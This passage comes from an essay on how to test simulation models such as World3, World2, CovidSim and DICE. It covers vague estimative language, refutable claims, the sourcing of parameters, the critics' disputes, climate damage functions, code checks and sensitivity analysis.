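In March 1951 American intelligence officials issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to write it, what odds they had in mind. According to Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability*, he answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

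So the board had agreed on a phrase but not on how likely an invasion was. When none came, a member who had meant 20 per cent could feel vindicated by the same sentence that should have embarrassed a member who had meant 80 per cent.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart to fix the meaning of a few expressions:

| Expression | Chance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points either way |
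| Probable | 75% | about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 |

Kent and his colleague reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned phrases such as "distinct possibility". Some officials liked their chart matching words to odds and pinned it to their walls. Others laughed at it or objected that it gave language a false precision, and Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. The worry about false precision is reasonable, but a wide range such as "between 20 and 60 per cent" expresses uncertainty well, and readers will all understand it the same way.

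Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a survey that found general agreement on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but much disagreement about other expressions. Kesselman (2008) reviewed 58 years of American intelligence estimates and found no consistent usage. The most common estimative word was "will", which expresses no uncertainty.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. He asked for numerical probabilities of clearly defined outcomes so that he could score them. Many experts whose forecasts failed still defended their theories, saying that the conditions had not been met, that the event had nearly happened, or that it was late. A defender of World3 could use any of these replies.

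*Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, discusses a 2010 open letter in which economists and commentators warned that the American central bank's bond purchases risked "currency debasement and inflation". Inflation stayed low, but when reporters contacted the signatories four years later, those who replied did not concede a mistake. They did not have to, because the letter gave no figure or deadline.

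### The parts of a refutable claim

A claim that can fail specifies a variable, a data series that measures it, a date, a range of values with a probability, the conditions under which the claim applies, and the result that would count against it.

Modelers can easily leave a variable undefined without noticing. In *Beyond the Limits*, the World3 team proposed holding industrial output at $350 per person a year and said this could provide the material comforts of Europe in 1990. Nordhaus took industrial output to mean national income and calculated that the figure was too low by a factor of 58. Dennis Meadows then told him that it referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars, which reduced the factor to 11. The claim was wrong under both definitions, but the size of the error depended on a definition that readers did not have.

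A claim can be impossible to test because no data series exists for it. World3 expresses persistent pollution as a multiple of its 1970 level, and no statistical office records such a quantity. Lomborg complained that this made the pollution forecasts hard to test, and he used deaths from air pollution instead. A defender of the model could fairly object that its pollution variable was not meant to represent air pollution.

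A claim should be tested at a date when rival projections disagree. The Club of Rome's article compares four World3 scenarios with data and notes that, for several variables, the scenarios separate clearly only after 2020. For those variables, a match with the data in 2010 would have supported all four scenarios, including the two that avoid a collapse.

The table below rewrites one claim from the 1992 standard run. According to Nordhaus, food production per person in that run peaks in 1994 and falls by 40 per cent over the next three decades. The table adds invented probabilities, margins and conditions for illustration, because World3 does not produce probabilities.

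| Part | Illustrative claim, as someone might have published it in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Variable | World food production per person |
| Data series | The index of food production per person from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, with the average for 1992–1996 set to 100 |
| Date | The average for 2023–2025 |
| Range and probability | 80% chance of a value between 45 and 75 (the run gives about 60); 99% chance of a value below 100 |
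| Conditions | No worldwide limits on births or industrial investment beyond the policies of 1992; no war or epidemic that kills more than 1% of humanity in a year |
| Result that counts against it | A value of 100 or more |

A value of 80 would lie outside the 80 per cent range, but a good forecaster should miss such a range one time in five, so a single miss is only weak evidence against the claim. Scoring rules can combine the results of many such forecasts. Under the claim, a value of 100 or more has a one in a hundred chance, so an author who saw it happen would have to give up the claim.

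The author could also add an earlier check for 2009, when a steady fall of 40 per cent over three decades would bring the index down to about 77. Lomborg, writing in 2012, saw no sign of a collapse in the food supply.

The conditions have to be just as specific. Several governments, most obviously China's, already had birth-control policies in 1992. Without the words "beyond the policies of 1992", a defender of the model could later call those policies a departure from business as usual. The clause on wars and epidemics is there because Meadows and colleagues left such events out of the model.

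### Testing a conditional claim

A claim of the form "if A, then B" is hard to test because only A happening without B would refute it. If A never happens, nothing else can refute it.

Meadows and colleagues warned of a "desperate land shortage before the year 2000" if population growth continued at the same rate and each person still needed 0.4 hectares of land for food. Critics have quoted the warning without the "if". Farmers raised their yields, and Lomborg's figure for land in use in 2012 works out at about 0.2 hectares per person. The condition therefore did not hold, and the lack of a shortage does not refute the warning. But we learn little from the warning, because its arithmetic was never in doubt. The team should have forecast how fast yields would rise, which was the uncertain part, instead of making constant yields a condition.

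An author should therefore state in advance which quantities are inputs set from outside the model and which the model is supposed to get right. World3 calculates the birth rate, so if births fall faster than in the standard run, that counts as an error in the model. CovidSim takes government policy as an input, so a change of policy excuses a missed projection.

Epidemic models have the further problem that publishing a projection can change the conditions it assumes. People who read that half a million may die will probably stay at home. eoinaldo compares this to the Lucas critique in economics, the point that predictions can alter the system they describe.

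The remedy is to publish a separate claim for each of several conditions, so that there is a number to compare with whatever happens. A simplified example uses the starting values from Report 9, a reproduction number (R) of 2.4 and 6.5 days between one infection and the next. It assumes that R falls in proportion to the number of contacts between people and that few people are immune yet. If contacts fall by half, R is 1.2, and the number of new infections per day roughly doubles in four weeks. If contacts fall by three-quarters, R is 0.6, and new infections per day drop by almost 90 per cent over the same period. After four weeks, researchers can look up how far contacts fell and compare the matching claim with the recorded infections.

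With a more complicated model, testers can enter the recorded conditions, rerun it with nothing else changed, and compare the output with what happened. If the original projection was wrong but the new run is right, the author misjudged the conditions. If the new run is also wrong, the model or the data is at fault.

Researchers have to measure the conditions independently of the outcome, for example by surveying people about their contacts. If they infer the fall in contacts from the number of deaths, they are calibrating the model again, and a match with those deaths doesn't test it.

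## Finding omissions, assumptions and guesses

Once modellers have committed themselves to a claim, a tester can examine what it rests on. A model's code does not show which numbers come from data and which are guesses. In World3, the number of people alive in 1900 and the harm that pollution does to health both appear as figures in the code, although demographers worked out the first from censuses and the Meadows team drew the second by hand. A tester can tell the two kinds apart without a computer, but it takes patience.

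### Making the inventory

The tester writes down every starting value, every constant and every point on every table function, notes where each came from, and gives it one of four labels:

- *Measured*: somebody counted or observed the quantity itself, as a census does.
- *Estimated*: somebody calculated it from data on something else. The Imperial team's reproduction number of 2.4, which it inferred from the growth of cases in Wuhan, belongs here.
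- *Judged*: people who know the subject gave a figure, and preferably a range.
- *Assumed*: the model needed a number and the modeller chose one.

For World3 the list has more than 400 entries. Meadows and colleagues did part of the sorting themselves in 1982. They described some of their parameters as physical or biological constants, some as social statistics that would probably change, and some as "pure guesses that are perhaps only of the right order of magnitude". They also admitted that nobody knows how much the planet can bear, which makes the four limits that stop growth in World3 fairly uninformed estimates:

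| Limit | Value in the standard run |
|---|---|
| Land that people could farm | 3.2 billion hectares, about twice the area in use |
| Highest yield per hectare | 6,000 kilograms a year, three times the 1970 average |
| Nonrenewable resources | 250 times the world's use in 1970 |
| Pollution that nature can absorb each year | 25 times the amount it absorbed in 1970 |

The equations also belong on the list, because the modelers chose their form. The World3 team worried about three such choices: each factory produces the same output no matter how many already exist, new investment gets whatever is left after other uses, and extra workers add almost nothing to output.

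Rules that keep a model within bounds are easy to overlook. Nordhaus (1975), in *World Modelling from the Bottom Up*, found one in the Bariloche model, which Argentine researchers had built as an answer to *The Limits to Growth*. Each year the computer chose whatever policy gave the longest life expectancy in that year, ignoring later years. Such a policy should consume everything and invest nothing, yet the results looked sensible because a rule held investment between 21 and 25 per cent of national income until a region had met everyone's basic needs. The modellers had in effect assumed the answer to one of the main questions, how much a poor country should save.

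Omissions are harder to list because they leave no line in the code. It helps to record each one as a chosen value of zero, such as zero strength for the link from prices to copper use. Modellers rarely spot their own omissions, so their opponents are the best people to ask. Meadows and colleagues admitted that critics of World3 had thought of tests that would not have occurred to the team because of its biases. The team considered most of those tests meaningless, but still advised sponsors to give every model to its strongest ideological enemies.

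### Grading the numbers

In *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a finer scale than these four labels. NUSAP is named after the five things that should accompany any figure in a policy argument: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For World3's resources, the numeral is 250 and the unit is years of use at the 1970 rate. The spread is the range of plausible values, perhaps a factor of ten either way. The assessment is a judgment of reliability, such as "speculative".

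Pedigree is the new part. It grades the way people arrived at the number, from 0 to 4 on several criteria. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues later used a version for environmental models that runs roughly as follows, with grades 3 and 1 in between:

| Grade | Is it the right quantity? | Data | Method | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure | Many direct measurements | Best available practice | Independent measurements of the same thing |
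| 2 | Well correlated stand-in | Calculated or modelled figures | Acceptable, with limited agreement on its reliability | Measurements that are not independent |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | None |

These grades for four of World3's numbers are illustrative. Another grader might change any of them by a point, so it is better to have several people grade the numbers and argue over the differences.

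| Number in World3 | Quantity | Data | Method | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population in 1970 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Subsistence food, 230 kg per person per year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Resource stock, 250 years | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of pollution on life expectancy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model's output may hardly depend on a parameter with a low grade, so the grade alone doesn't make the model wrong. Van der Sluijs and colleagues therefore plotted each parameter of an energy model by its grade and by how strongly it affected the output. The parameters that need work have low grades and strongly affect the output.

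### Asking experts without hiding the guess

When nobody can measure a number, a modeller can ask experts to estimate it. In the method Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), each expert privately gives three values for every unknown: a middle one, a low one with a 5 per cent chance that the truth lies below it, and a high one with a 5 per cent chance that the truth lies above it. The analysts mix in test questions whose answers only they know. An expert whose ranges contain the truth about nine times in ten is well calibrated, and among the well-calibrated experts, those with narrower ranges get more weight. The analysts then combine the weighted answers into a single distribution.

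Suppose a panel did this for World3's resource stock and its estimates ranged from 100 to 3,000 years. The modeller would run World3 many times with values from across that range, and the published result would show the uncertainty that the single figure of 250 years leaves out.

Nordhaus asked for something close to this in 1975, when he wanted modellers to put a probability distribution on their parameters and report the distribution of results. He was objecting to the habit of defending a guess as "conservative". The Bariloche team had assumed no technical progress, as a kind of worst case, but was optimistic about energy and raw materials, so nobody could say how cautious the mixture was. Nordhaus recognized that the exercise would be prohibitively expensive for a model with hundreds or thousands of parameters, and he counted this against such models, calling them "simply too big to evaluate".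 Cheap computing has weakened the objection, though a panel would still need a very long time to estimate hundreds of ranges.

Expert elicitation has weaknesses too. The questions used to test experts usually have answers somebody can already look up, and skill at those may not carry over to questions about 2100. Experts from one school can all make the same mistake. The World3 team came to think that people's willingness to accept low or high limits depends on their culture, ideology and even identity, so the choice of panel could determine the result. The remedy is to publish who sat on the panel and what each member said.

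### How much data was in World2?

Forrester's World2 is small enough to go through by hand. Sam Cole, a physicist in the University of Sussex group that examined both world models, concluded that the only real data in it appeared to be world population in 1900 and in 1970. The rest came from Forrester's "vision of how the real world operates", according to the passage that eoinaldo quotes. In *World Dynamics: Measurement without Data* (1973), Nordhaus counted 43 variables and 22 curved relationships in the model and wrote that none came from actual data or empirical studies.

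Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the world models, disputes this in *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018). He points out that Nordhaus spoke of variables and relationships but left out the constants, some of which did come from data. He adds that Newton too devised a law he found plausible instead of fitting a curve to observations. But Newton's law then matched planetary positions that astronomers had recorded for centuries. World2's curves had passed no comparable test before Forrester presented their implications to Congress.

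Forrester gave a different kind of answer in *On Growth*, a book of interviews about the controversy (Oltmans, 1974). He said that people have many correct observations about how others respond to pressure, and that the modeller's task is to select from these and connect them. This is a fair description of expert judgement. In the inventory's terms, most of World2 is therefore judged rather than invented, but by one expert who gave no ranges, so Nordhaus's title exaggerates only slightly.

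### Do richer people have more children?

Nordhaus's first specific objection was about population. Forrester, he said, made it grow faster as people became richer, while almost every study had found the opposite. Forrester's tables are more subtle than that. Births fall as the standard of living rises, but deaths fall faster. With food, crowding and pollution at their neutral values, the tables give:

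| Material standard of living (1970 average = 1) | Births per 1,000 people | Deaths per 1,000 people | Population growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44 | 50 | −0.6% |
| 1 | 40 | 28 | +1.2% |
| 2 | 34 | 20 | +1.4% |
| 4 | 28 | 14 | +1.4% |

On World2's curves, the population of a rich, well-fed and clean world grows by 1.4 per cent a year, and only hunger, crowding, pollution or poverty can stop that growth. Nordhaus called this assumption an iron law that leaves everybody on the edge of starvation. He built a simplified version of World2 in which population instead stays level or shrinks slowly, and the modelled world became richer than any before it.

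Robert Solow, an economist at the same institute as Forrester, raised the same point in 1973. He argued that the assumptions determined the results, and that one of them, that population growth rises with income, contradicted the experience of countries where birth rates had fallen as people grew richer.

Forrester and his colleagues Gilbert Low and Nathaniel Mass replied in *Policy Sciences* in 1974 that Nordhaus had compared one curve, which shows the effect of living standards when all else stays fixed, with historical figures in which food, crowding and pollution were also changing. When they ran the whole model and plotted its birth rate against income, the pattern resembled the historical one. They concluded that Nordhaus's own data supported World2.

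They were right that when several causes change at once, nobody can read the effect of one of them straight off the record. But their run shows only that the curve is consistent with the data, as many other curves would be. The reply also fails at the rich end of the table, which matters most for the future. In 1970 the United States was about four times as rich as the world average and had 18 births per 1,000 people, not the 28 the curve implies. Including the other influences widens the gap, because plentiful food and open space raise the birth rate in World2. The United States is relevant even though Forrester's curves describe the whole world, because his model was meant to show what happens as the rest of the world gets richer, and rich countries were the only evidence available.

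Nordhaus and Solow's objection about births holds against World2 but not against World3, although Nordhaus told Oltmans he thought it applied to both. In World3, the Meadows team made desired family size fall as industry grows, and the model still collapses because resource costs use up the capital.

### Is there no technical progress?

Nordhaus's second objection was that these models leave out invention. He cited the economists John Kendrick and Edward Denison, who had found that output per unit of input rose by 1.5 to 3 per cent a year over the previous century. If that continued from 1970 to 2100, the same labour, land and machines would produce 7 to 47 times as much.

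Forrester was surprised that anyone could think he had forgotten technology. He told Oltmans that capital in World2 includes education and the results of research, because knowledge accumulates like machinery, needs constant investment and decays at about the same rate. This is partly sensible, since every generation has to learn its skills again. But Kendrick and Denison had measured the growth that remains after counting capital, and merging knowledge with capital assumes there is none. A new steelworks adds only its own output, whereas a way to make steel with less coal can spread to every steelworks.

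World3 represents technology in more detail. Its standard run includes medicine, birth control, better crop yields and improved mining, which spread as long as the modelled economy can pay for them. The user can switch on recycling, pollution control and several other technologies at a chosen date. The team left out inventions that nobody could yet imagine.

The Sussex group objected to the switches. It wanted technical progress to continue year after year, and when it added this to the model, catastrophe was postponed indefinitely. *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways* (Cassen and Cointe, 2022) reports that both Nordhaus and the Sussex group found that small changes in the rate of progress could be enough to do this. The Meadows team answered that adding exponential technologies to a model naturally makes exponential growth possible. It accused its critics of treating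 technology as free, purely beneficial and able to push back physical limits for ever.

A simple calculation shows why neither side could concede. Suppose the economy grows by 4 per cent a year and draws on a fixed stock of resources. The table shows how long the stock lasts if engineers steadily reduce the resources needed per unit of output.

| Yearly fall in resources per unit of output | Stock of 250 years' use | Stock of 2,500 years' use |
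|---|---|---|
| None | 60 years | 115 years |
| 2% | 90 years | 200 years |
| 4% | 250 years | 2,500 years |
| 5% | Never runs out | Never runs out |

Without savings in resource use, a tenfold error in the stock shifts the date of the crisis by only 55 years. This explains why the Meadows team felt safe with such a rough guess about limits. The yearly rate of saving determines whether there is a crisis at all. A one-time switch that halves resource use delays the crisis by less than twenty years at 4 per cent growth.

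The team assumed that savings come in single steps and Sussex assumed that they never stop, but neither had measured the key number, how long such progress can last. *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025), which sides with the Meadows team, quotes a 2020 review by Hickel and Kallis that found no evidence that the world as a whole can keep growing while its total resource use falls. That counts against Sussex's assumption, but the history of falling energy and metal use per unit of output still contradicts the team's.

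The critics need correcting on one point, because the technology runs in *The Limits to Growth* were generous in another way. The technologies took effect at once and cost nothing. Meadows and colleagues report that outcomes became much worse when they later added costs and delays.

### Prices and substitutes

The third objection was that the models had no prices. Nordhaus said that when resources run short in World2, firms don't economise or recycle and people "keep going over the cliff one after another". In a real economy, scarcity raises the price, which encourages people to use less, look for more and switch to something else.

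Forrester replied that a price cannot create ore in the ground and only decides who gets what is left. His model represents a rising price as a growing effort to extract resources, which lowers living standards as it would in reality. He quoted the economist Henry Wallich, who doubted that markets foresee shortages decades ahead. He also expected adding prices and money to make the modelled world less stable.

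Forrester was right that the extraction term captures part of what a price does, but it leaves out how users respond. In World2, people use fewer resources per head only when they become poorer, while a manufacturer facing expensive copper may switch to aluminium and go on making the same product. World2 also combines all resources into a single stock. This assumes that any mineral can easily replace any other, which is too optimistic, and that nothing outside the stock can replace any of them, which is too pessimistic about sunlight and materials too common to run out. Nordhaus had examples of both problems: natural gas was already scarce, and the fuel for some kinds of fusion was practically unlimited.

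The world models had left out the response to scarcity. The standard economic theory of growth, which Solow had founded, also had a gap, since it left out natural resources. In December 1973 Solow told the American Economic Association that he had, like everyone else, been "suckered into reading the Limits to Growth". He and others then began to put exhaustible resources into their growth models.

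### Can a critic take a model apart?

These exchanges reflected a disagreement about method. Forrester held that a critic must judge a model as a whole, since its behaviour results from interactions between its parts. Nordhaus judged it equation by equation, complaining, for example, that doubling both blast furnaces and ore fields in World2 would quadruple the output of pig iron. Bardi answers in Resilience that the other equations would correct this. Neither settles the question, since Bardi points to no model run that shows the correction and, by his account, Nordhaus offered none that shows the quadrupling.

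Running the whole model is the right way to find out how it behaves, but it does not show whether each part is true, because an error in the birth rate can hide an error in the death rate. Testers therefore also need to check the parts separately. A defender who accepts only tests of the whole model rules out most ways of finding a mistake.

The same readers rarely saw both sides of exchanges like these. The *Economic Journal* printed Nordhaus's attack but not Forrester's reply. Bardi infers that the editors refused the reply, though he has no record that Forrester asked them to print it.

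### Models of Doom

The Sussex critique, by the university's Science Policy Research Unit, appeared in 1973 as *Thinking about the Future* and in the United States as *Models of Doom*. Hayes, in *American Scientist*, considers it the most carefully argued rebuttal. Thirteen researchers wrote it after Donella and Dennis Meadows had visited them and handed over their technical reports.

Cole found that World3 had three times as many equations as World2 but was based on no better data. The World3 team had often inferred how countries change over time by comparing rich and poor countries in a single year. This inference is safe only if poor countries will follow the same path as rich ones. Cole and the mathematician Robert Curnow wrote that without firm evidence on how pollution, farming and industry affect each other, "any relationship assumed in the model must be arbitrary".

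The group also argued that the model normally produced overshoot and collapse because the structure of its capital sector left no room for a flexible response to new circumstances. The psychologist Marie Jahoda, who chaired the project, said that the model lacked one variable, man. Cassen and Cointe note that the group could hardly explain the omission except by the modellers' political commitments.

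In the American edition, the Meadows team replied that Sussex had attacked "the straw man of perfection". Society makes decisions every day, the team said, and has to use the best available model rather than wait for a perfect one. MacNeil agrees and accuses the Sussex group of making a fetish of precise data.

The reply is fair as far as it goes. A rough model can be better than none, and it is more open to inspection than the unwritten model in a minister's head. But Sussex was asking for something less than perfection. It wanted to know whether the conclusion survives when one reasonable guess replaces another, and a modeller can answer that without any new data. (The attempts to answer it by changing the parameters produced a dispute of their own.)

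The team also changed its mind about what counts as evidence. When critics complained that the pollution equations were largely opinion, Meadows answered that the numbers were good because the model fitted the trends from 1900 to 1970, according to Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976), a reprinted press report. In 1982 the team wrote that it was not much impressed by such a fit, because it is not difficult to achieve. The later view is correct, so the pollution equations have no support beyond the judgement of the people who wrote them.

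### The pollution that the critics dismissed

Critics were right that World3's pollution variable was a guess, but they drew the wrong conclusion from this. The Sussex researcher Craig Sinclair argued that pollution should remain a local concern because reliable global data were so scarce, and that nobody could firmly recommend safe levels while the effects were so uncertain. This amounts to replacing a doubtful number with zero, when the uncertainty was a reason to use a wide range of estimates that included serious harm.

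One global pollutant did have an excellent record. Scientists had been measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958. *The Limits to Growth* forecast its rise well, but eoinaldo observes that both the critics and the people who answered them overlooked this. Most economists were arguing about minerals. When the debate revived in 1992, the economist Martin Weitzman considered only exhaustible resources and concluded that they were not a serious obstacle to growth.

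Nordhaus saw the limits of prices more clearly than most. He told Oltmans that prices ration coal and ores because somebody owns them, but can't be expected to protect clean air and water, which no one owns. He said prices had failed "for our atmospheric resources". By 1992 he estimated that greenhouse warming would cost between 0 and 2 per cent of world income in the middle of the twenty-first century.

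None of this shows that World3 itself was right. Its pollution variable represents long-lasting poisons in general, and the curve that converts them into deaths is as much a guess as it was in 1972. The team was right to include pollution but had no good way to estimate how much it mattered.

### When a simplification is harmless

Every model leaves things out, and an omission on the inventory is a fault only if putting the detail back changes the answer to the stated question. The World3 team ran this test at least once. Donella Meadows was unsure how finely to divide the population by age, so she built four versions, with 1, 4, 15 and 65 age groups. Four groups were enough for a question about overshoot, so she kept four, but they would be far too few for estimating how many hospital beds an epidemic will fill.

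Treating the world as a single region, by contrast, can change a model's results. Cole and Curnow found that World2 gave inconsistent results when they split it into developed and developing countries. World3's food curve shows why. In the earlier example, everyone got twice the subsistence ration and lived 33.6 years on average. If half the people instead get three and a half times the subsistence ration and the other half get only half of it, the average ration is the same, but the food multipliers are about 1.33 and 0.5, and average life expectancy drops to between 25 and 26 years. The well-fed half gains fewer years from the extra food than the underfed half loses from the shortage. When a curve bends like this, applying it to an average gives the wrong answer, and the error grows with inequality. An epidemic model that omits voluntary caution fails the same test, because the number of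 deaths changes when people stay at home without being asked.

The planner Douglass Lee was harsher about the big urban models of the 1960s, which were supposed to simulate housing, jobs and traffic across whole American cities. In *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* (1973) he listed seven sins, among them trying to explain too much at once, demanding enormous amounts of data, and being so complicated that nobody could follow the interactions within them. They were also too coarse to help with most decisions. Lee thought every purpose their builders had offered could be achieved in a better way or replaced by a better purpose. He advised planners to start from a particular problem instead of a method and to build only very simple models.

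World3 has the combination Lee criticized, too much scope and too little detail. It covers all of human society but represents each age group by one average person. Nordhaus made a similar criticism of World2, saying that with 43 nonlinear relations "you don't have a prayer of understanding what you've built". But World2's most damaging assumption, its birth and death curves, would have been just as damaging in a model of three equations, though easier to find.

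Modellers still build models whose assumptions dictate the output. One recent example is Earth4All, a world model whose builders include Jørgen Randers of the original *Limits* team. *Earth4All model review* (2024) describes it as a set of control functions that force a preset output for each assumed policy, instead of a model of causes and feedbacks. The five great policy changes in the accompanying book do not appear in the model. The modelled world breaks down after 2100 in two of its scenarios, because the built-in instructions stop at that date and nothing else keeps the model on course.

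### The climate damage function

The most consequential guess of this sort now sits in climate economics, and Nordhaus put it there. His DICE model, which he began to publish in the early 1990s, weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the harm from warming. To do so it needs a damage function, an equation that turns degrees into lost income. In recent versions it is simply:

*share of world income lost = a × (warming in °C)²*

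In the 2023 version *a* is about 0.0035, so 3 degrees of warming costs 3.1 per cent of income.

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, attacked such functions in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013). He called them "completely made up", without a basis in theory or data, and said the models gave a false impression of knowledge. Nordhaus had criticized Forrester in similar terms forty years earlier. Pindyck's charge is too strong in one respect, because Nordhaus fitted *a* to published estimates of damage. In the 2016 version, Nordhaus then added a quarter for harms that those studies had left out. The inventory should therefore list *a* as partly estimated and partly judged, and the square as assumed.

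The square matters most. Weitzman showed this by adding a second, steeper term that hardly registers at low temperatures:

| Warming | Loss with the square alone | Loss with Weitzman's extra term |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 6 °C | 8% | 50% |

So far the world has seen only the warming in the top row, where no data could distinguish the two. Weitzman's term is also a guess, and he presented it as one. Pindyck later used elicitation, asking several hundred economists and climate scientists how likely they thought very large losses were, which at least makes the guess explicit.

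Other economists have tried to replace the guess with statistics, with widely differing results. In DICE, one more degree of warming from today's temperature costs a little over 1 per cent of world income. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig put it at 12 per cent in a 2024 working paper. Earlier statistical studies had mostly compared each country's hot years with its cool years, a method that cancels out any effect that hits the whole world at once. Bilal and Känzig used global temperature instead, which captures more of the harm but leaves only a few decades of one world's history to learn from.

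Errors in statistical estimates can also be harder to spot than guesses. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz estimated in *Nature* that past emissions had already committed the world to a 19 per cent loss of income within 26 years. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors, used the estimate in the scenarios it offers for testing how banks would cope with climate change. In August 2025 three other economists reported that removing faulty figures for a single country, Uzbekistan, cut the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions from 62 to 23 per cent. *Nature* retracted the paper that December.

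As of 2026, economists have not agreed on a damage function. A January 2025 executive order directed the US Environmental Protection Agency to consider dropping the estimated cost of carbon emissions from federal decisions. Doing so would in practice set the damage at zero, which is lower than any figure in this dispute.

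## Checking the code and varying the inputs

Even if all the numbers in a model are sound, the program may mishandle them. Verification means checking for such errors. The first requirement is that an outsider can get the program, run it and obtain the published results. When Report 9 came out on 16 March 2020, nobody outside Imperial College could do this with CovidSim.

### The dispute over the CovidSim code

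In early 2020 the program was a single file of some 15,000 lines. Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, said it was not a mess but was "all in my head, completely undocumented", and that nobody else would be able to use it. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020), which quotes the remark, calls this defensible given the tight deadline, but says that in a safety-critical field, where a fault can kill people, such code would significantly undermine confidence in the results.

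Over the following weeks professional programmers helped the team tidy the code, and Imperial published the reworked version in May. By then the lockdown was a bitter political issue, and its critics had begun to attack the program. The Spectator's *Can we trust Neil Ferguson's computer code?* (2020) came out on 8 May, and software engineers quoted elsewhere in the British press called the code "totally unreliable" and a "buggy mess". John Carmack, a well-known video-game developer, had a higher opinion of the code, though he was not an independent judge, having spent a few weeks working on it. In Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*, he says that it did better under code-analysis tools than a lot of more modern code, and that the bugs were generally in parts of the program that no run used.

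Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, independently reran all the simulations on a high-performance computer belonging to the university's Department of Applied Mathematics and Theoretical Physics. He had co-founded Codecheck, a project that reruns the computations behind scientific papers. *CODECHECK* (Eglen and Nüst, 2026) describes the procedure: the checker takes a paper with its code and data, runs the code, compares the results, and contacts the authors if something breaks. CODECHECK (2020) published Eglen's certificate on 29 May.

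Eglen's output was identical to Ferguson's from the same version of the program. It differed from the numbers in Report 9, mostly by less than 5 per cent, for three reasons. Report 9 had used a single run for each case, while the new figures averaged ten. The population files were slightly different. The reworked program was also deterministic, so the same settings always gave the same output. CovidSim uses random numbers to decide who infects whom, so two runs can legitimately differ, but a tester has trouble telling chance from a bug if the program can't repeat a run.

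Two other groups also reproduced Report 9. Researchers in Amsterdam, London and Poznań used the original, unpublished version of the code and matched the report exactly on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, but not on a Linux machine. *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, by an Edinburgh team, used the public code and obtained the projections that the government had seen in March.

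### What a rerun proves

These reruns rule out some problems, such as a copying error in the report or results that nobody can reproduce, as happened with the RfF model. They do not show that the program is correct, because a line that divides by the wrong number will do so on Eglen's computer too. Chawla (2020) explained in *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts* that the check did not review the simulation's scientific accuracy, and the University of Cambridge said that Eglen had not reviewed the epidemiology. Yet Imperial College London, in *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections*, credited the check with confirming the "quality" of the code, which Eglen had not assessed.

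Horner and Symons (2020), in *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling*, assessed the code and found about 10,000 executable statements, half of them in one file. Around half of the code was extremely complex by a standard measure, mostly because of nested "if" conditions. Programmers make more errors in complex code. The public archive contained no specification, design document or test plan.

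The missing specification is the most serious of these gaps. Testers need a written statement of what a program should do, because the code alone may not reveal it. Horner and Symons describe a program at a European research institute that looked like control software for a nuclear reactor. It had once been used for that, but by 1995 the institute used it only to test the performance of other software.

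Horner and Symons want epidemic simulators to meet the standards engineers apply to aircraft and car controls, because an error could do comparable harm. Scientists rarely work to anything like those standards. Chawla quotes a blogger who thought the Imperial code looked "horrible" but said this was to be expected from people who are not software specialists. Both positions are reasonable, and neither identifies an error that changed the results.

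The best-known number, 510,000 deaths, is unlikely to be grossly wrong, because the rough hand calculation in the first section came close to it. But nobody can work out on paper how closing schools and isolating cases would combine, so the tester has to rely on the program to compare policies.

Testers can check a model's code on cases where they already know the answer. In an epidemic model, if they set the chance of infection to zero, nobody should fall ill. If they remove the households, schools and workplaces so that everyone mixes with everyone, the share of people infected should match the textbook formula. In World3, halving the time step should leave the curves almost unchanged.

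A separately written program is a stronger check than a rerun of the original, because two programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake. *Epidemiological Agent-Based Modelling Software (Epiabm)* (2022) presents a documented re-implementation of CovidSim that others can compare with the original. World3 has several such re-implementations.

### Changing one input at a time

Even when the code works as intended, a model's results depend on its inputs, many of which are guesses. In the simplest form of sensitivity analysis, the tester changes one input by, say, 10 per cent, runs the model, notes the difference, and restores the input before changing the next. World3 has about 400 numbers, so trying each one higher and lower takes about 800 runs. The Meadows team tested the model in roughly this way, changing numbers by hand and inspecting the curves.

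Vermeulen and De Jongh (1976), in *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model*, went about it more methodically. Among the most influential parameters they found the 28 years in the life-expectancy equation, the 30 years in the birth equation, the number of children that couples want, and three numbers from the capital sector. Those three are the capital needed per unit of output, the lifetime of machinery and the share of output that people consume. (When Nebel (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, refitted the model to later data, the lifetime of machinery was among the numbers that changed most.)

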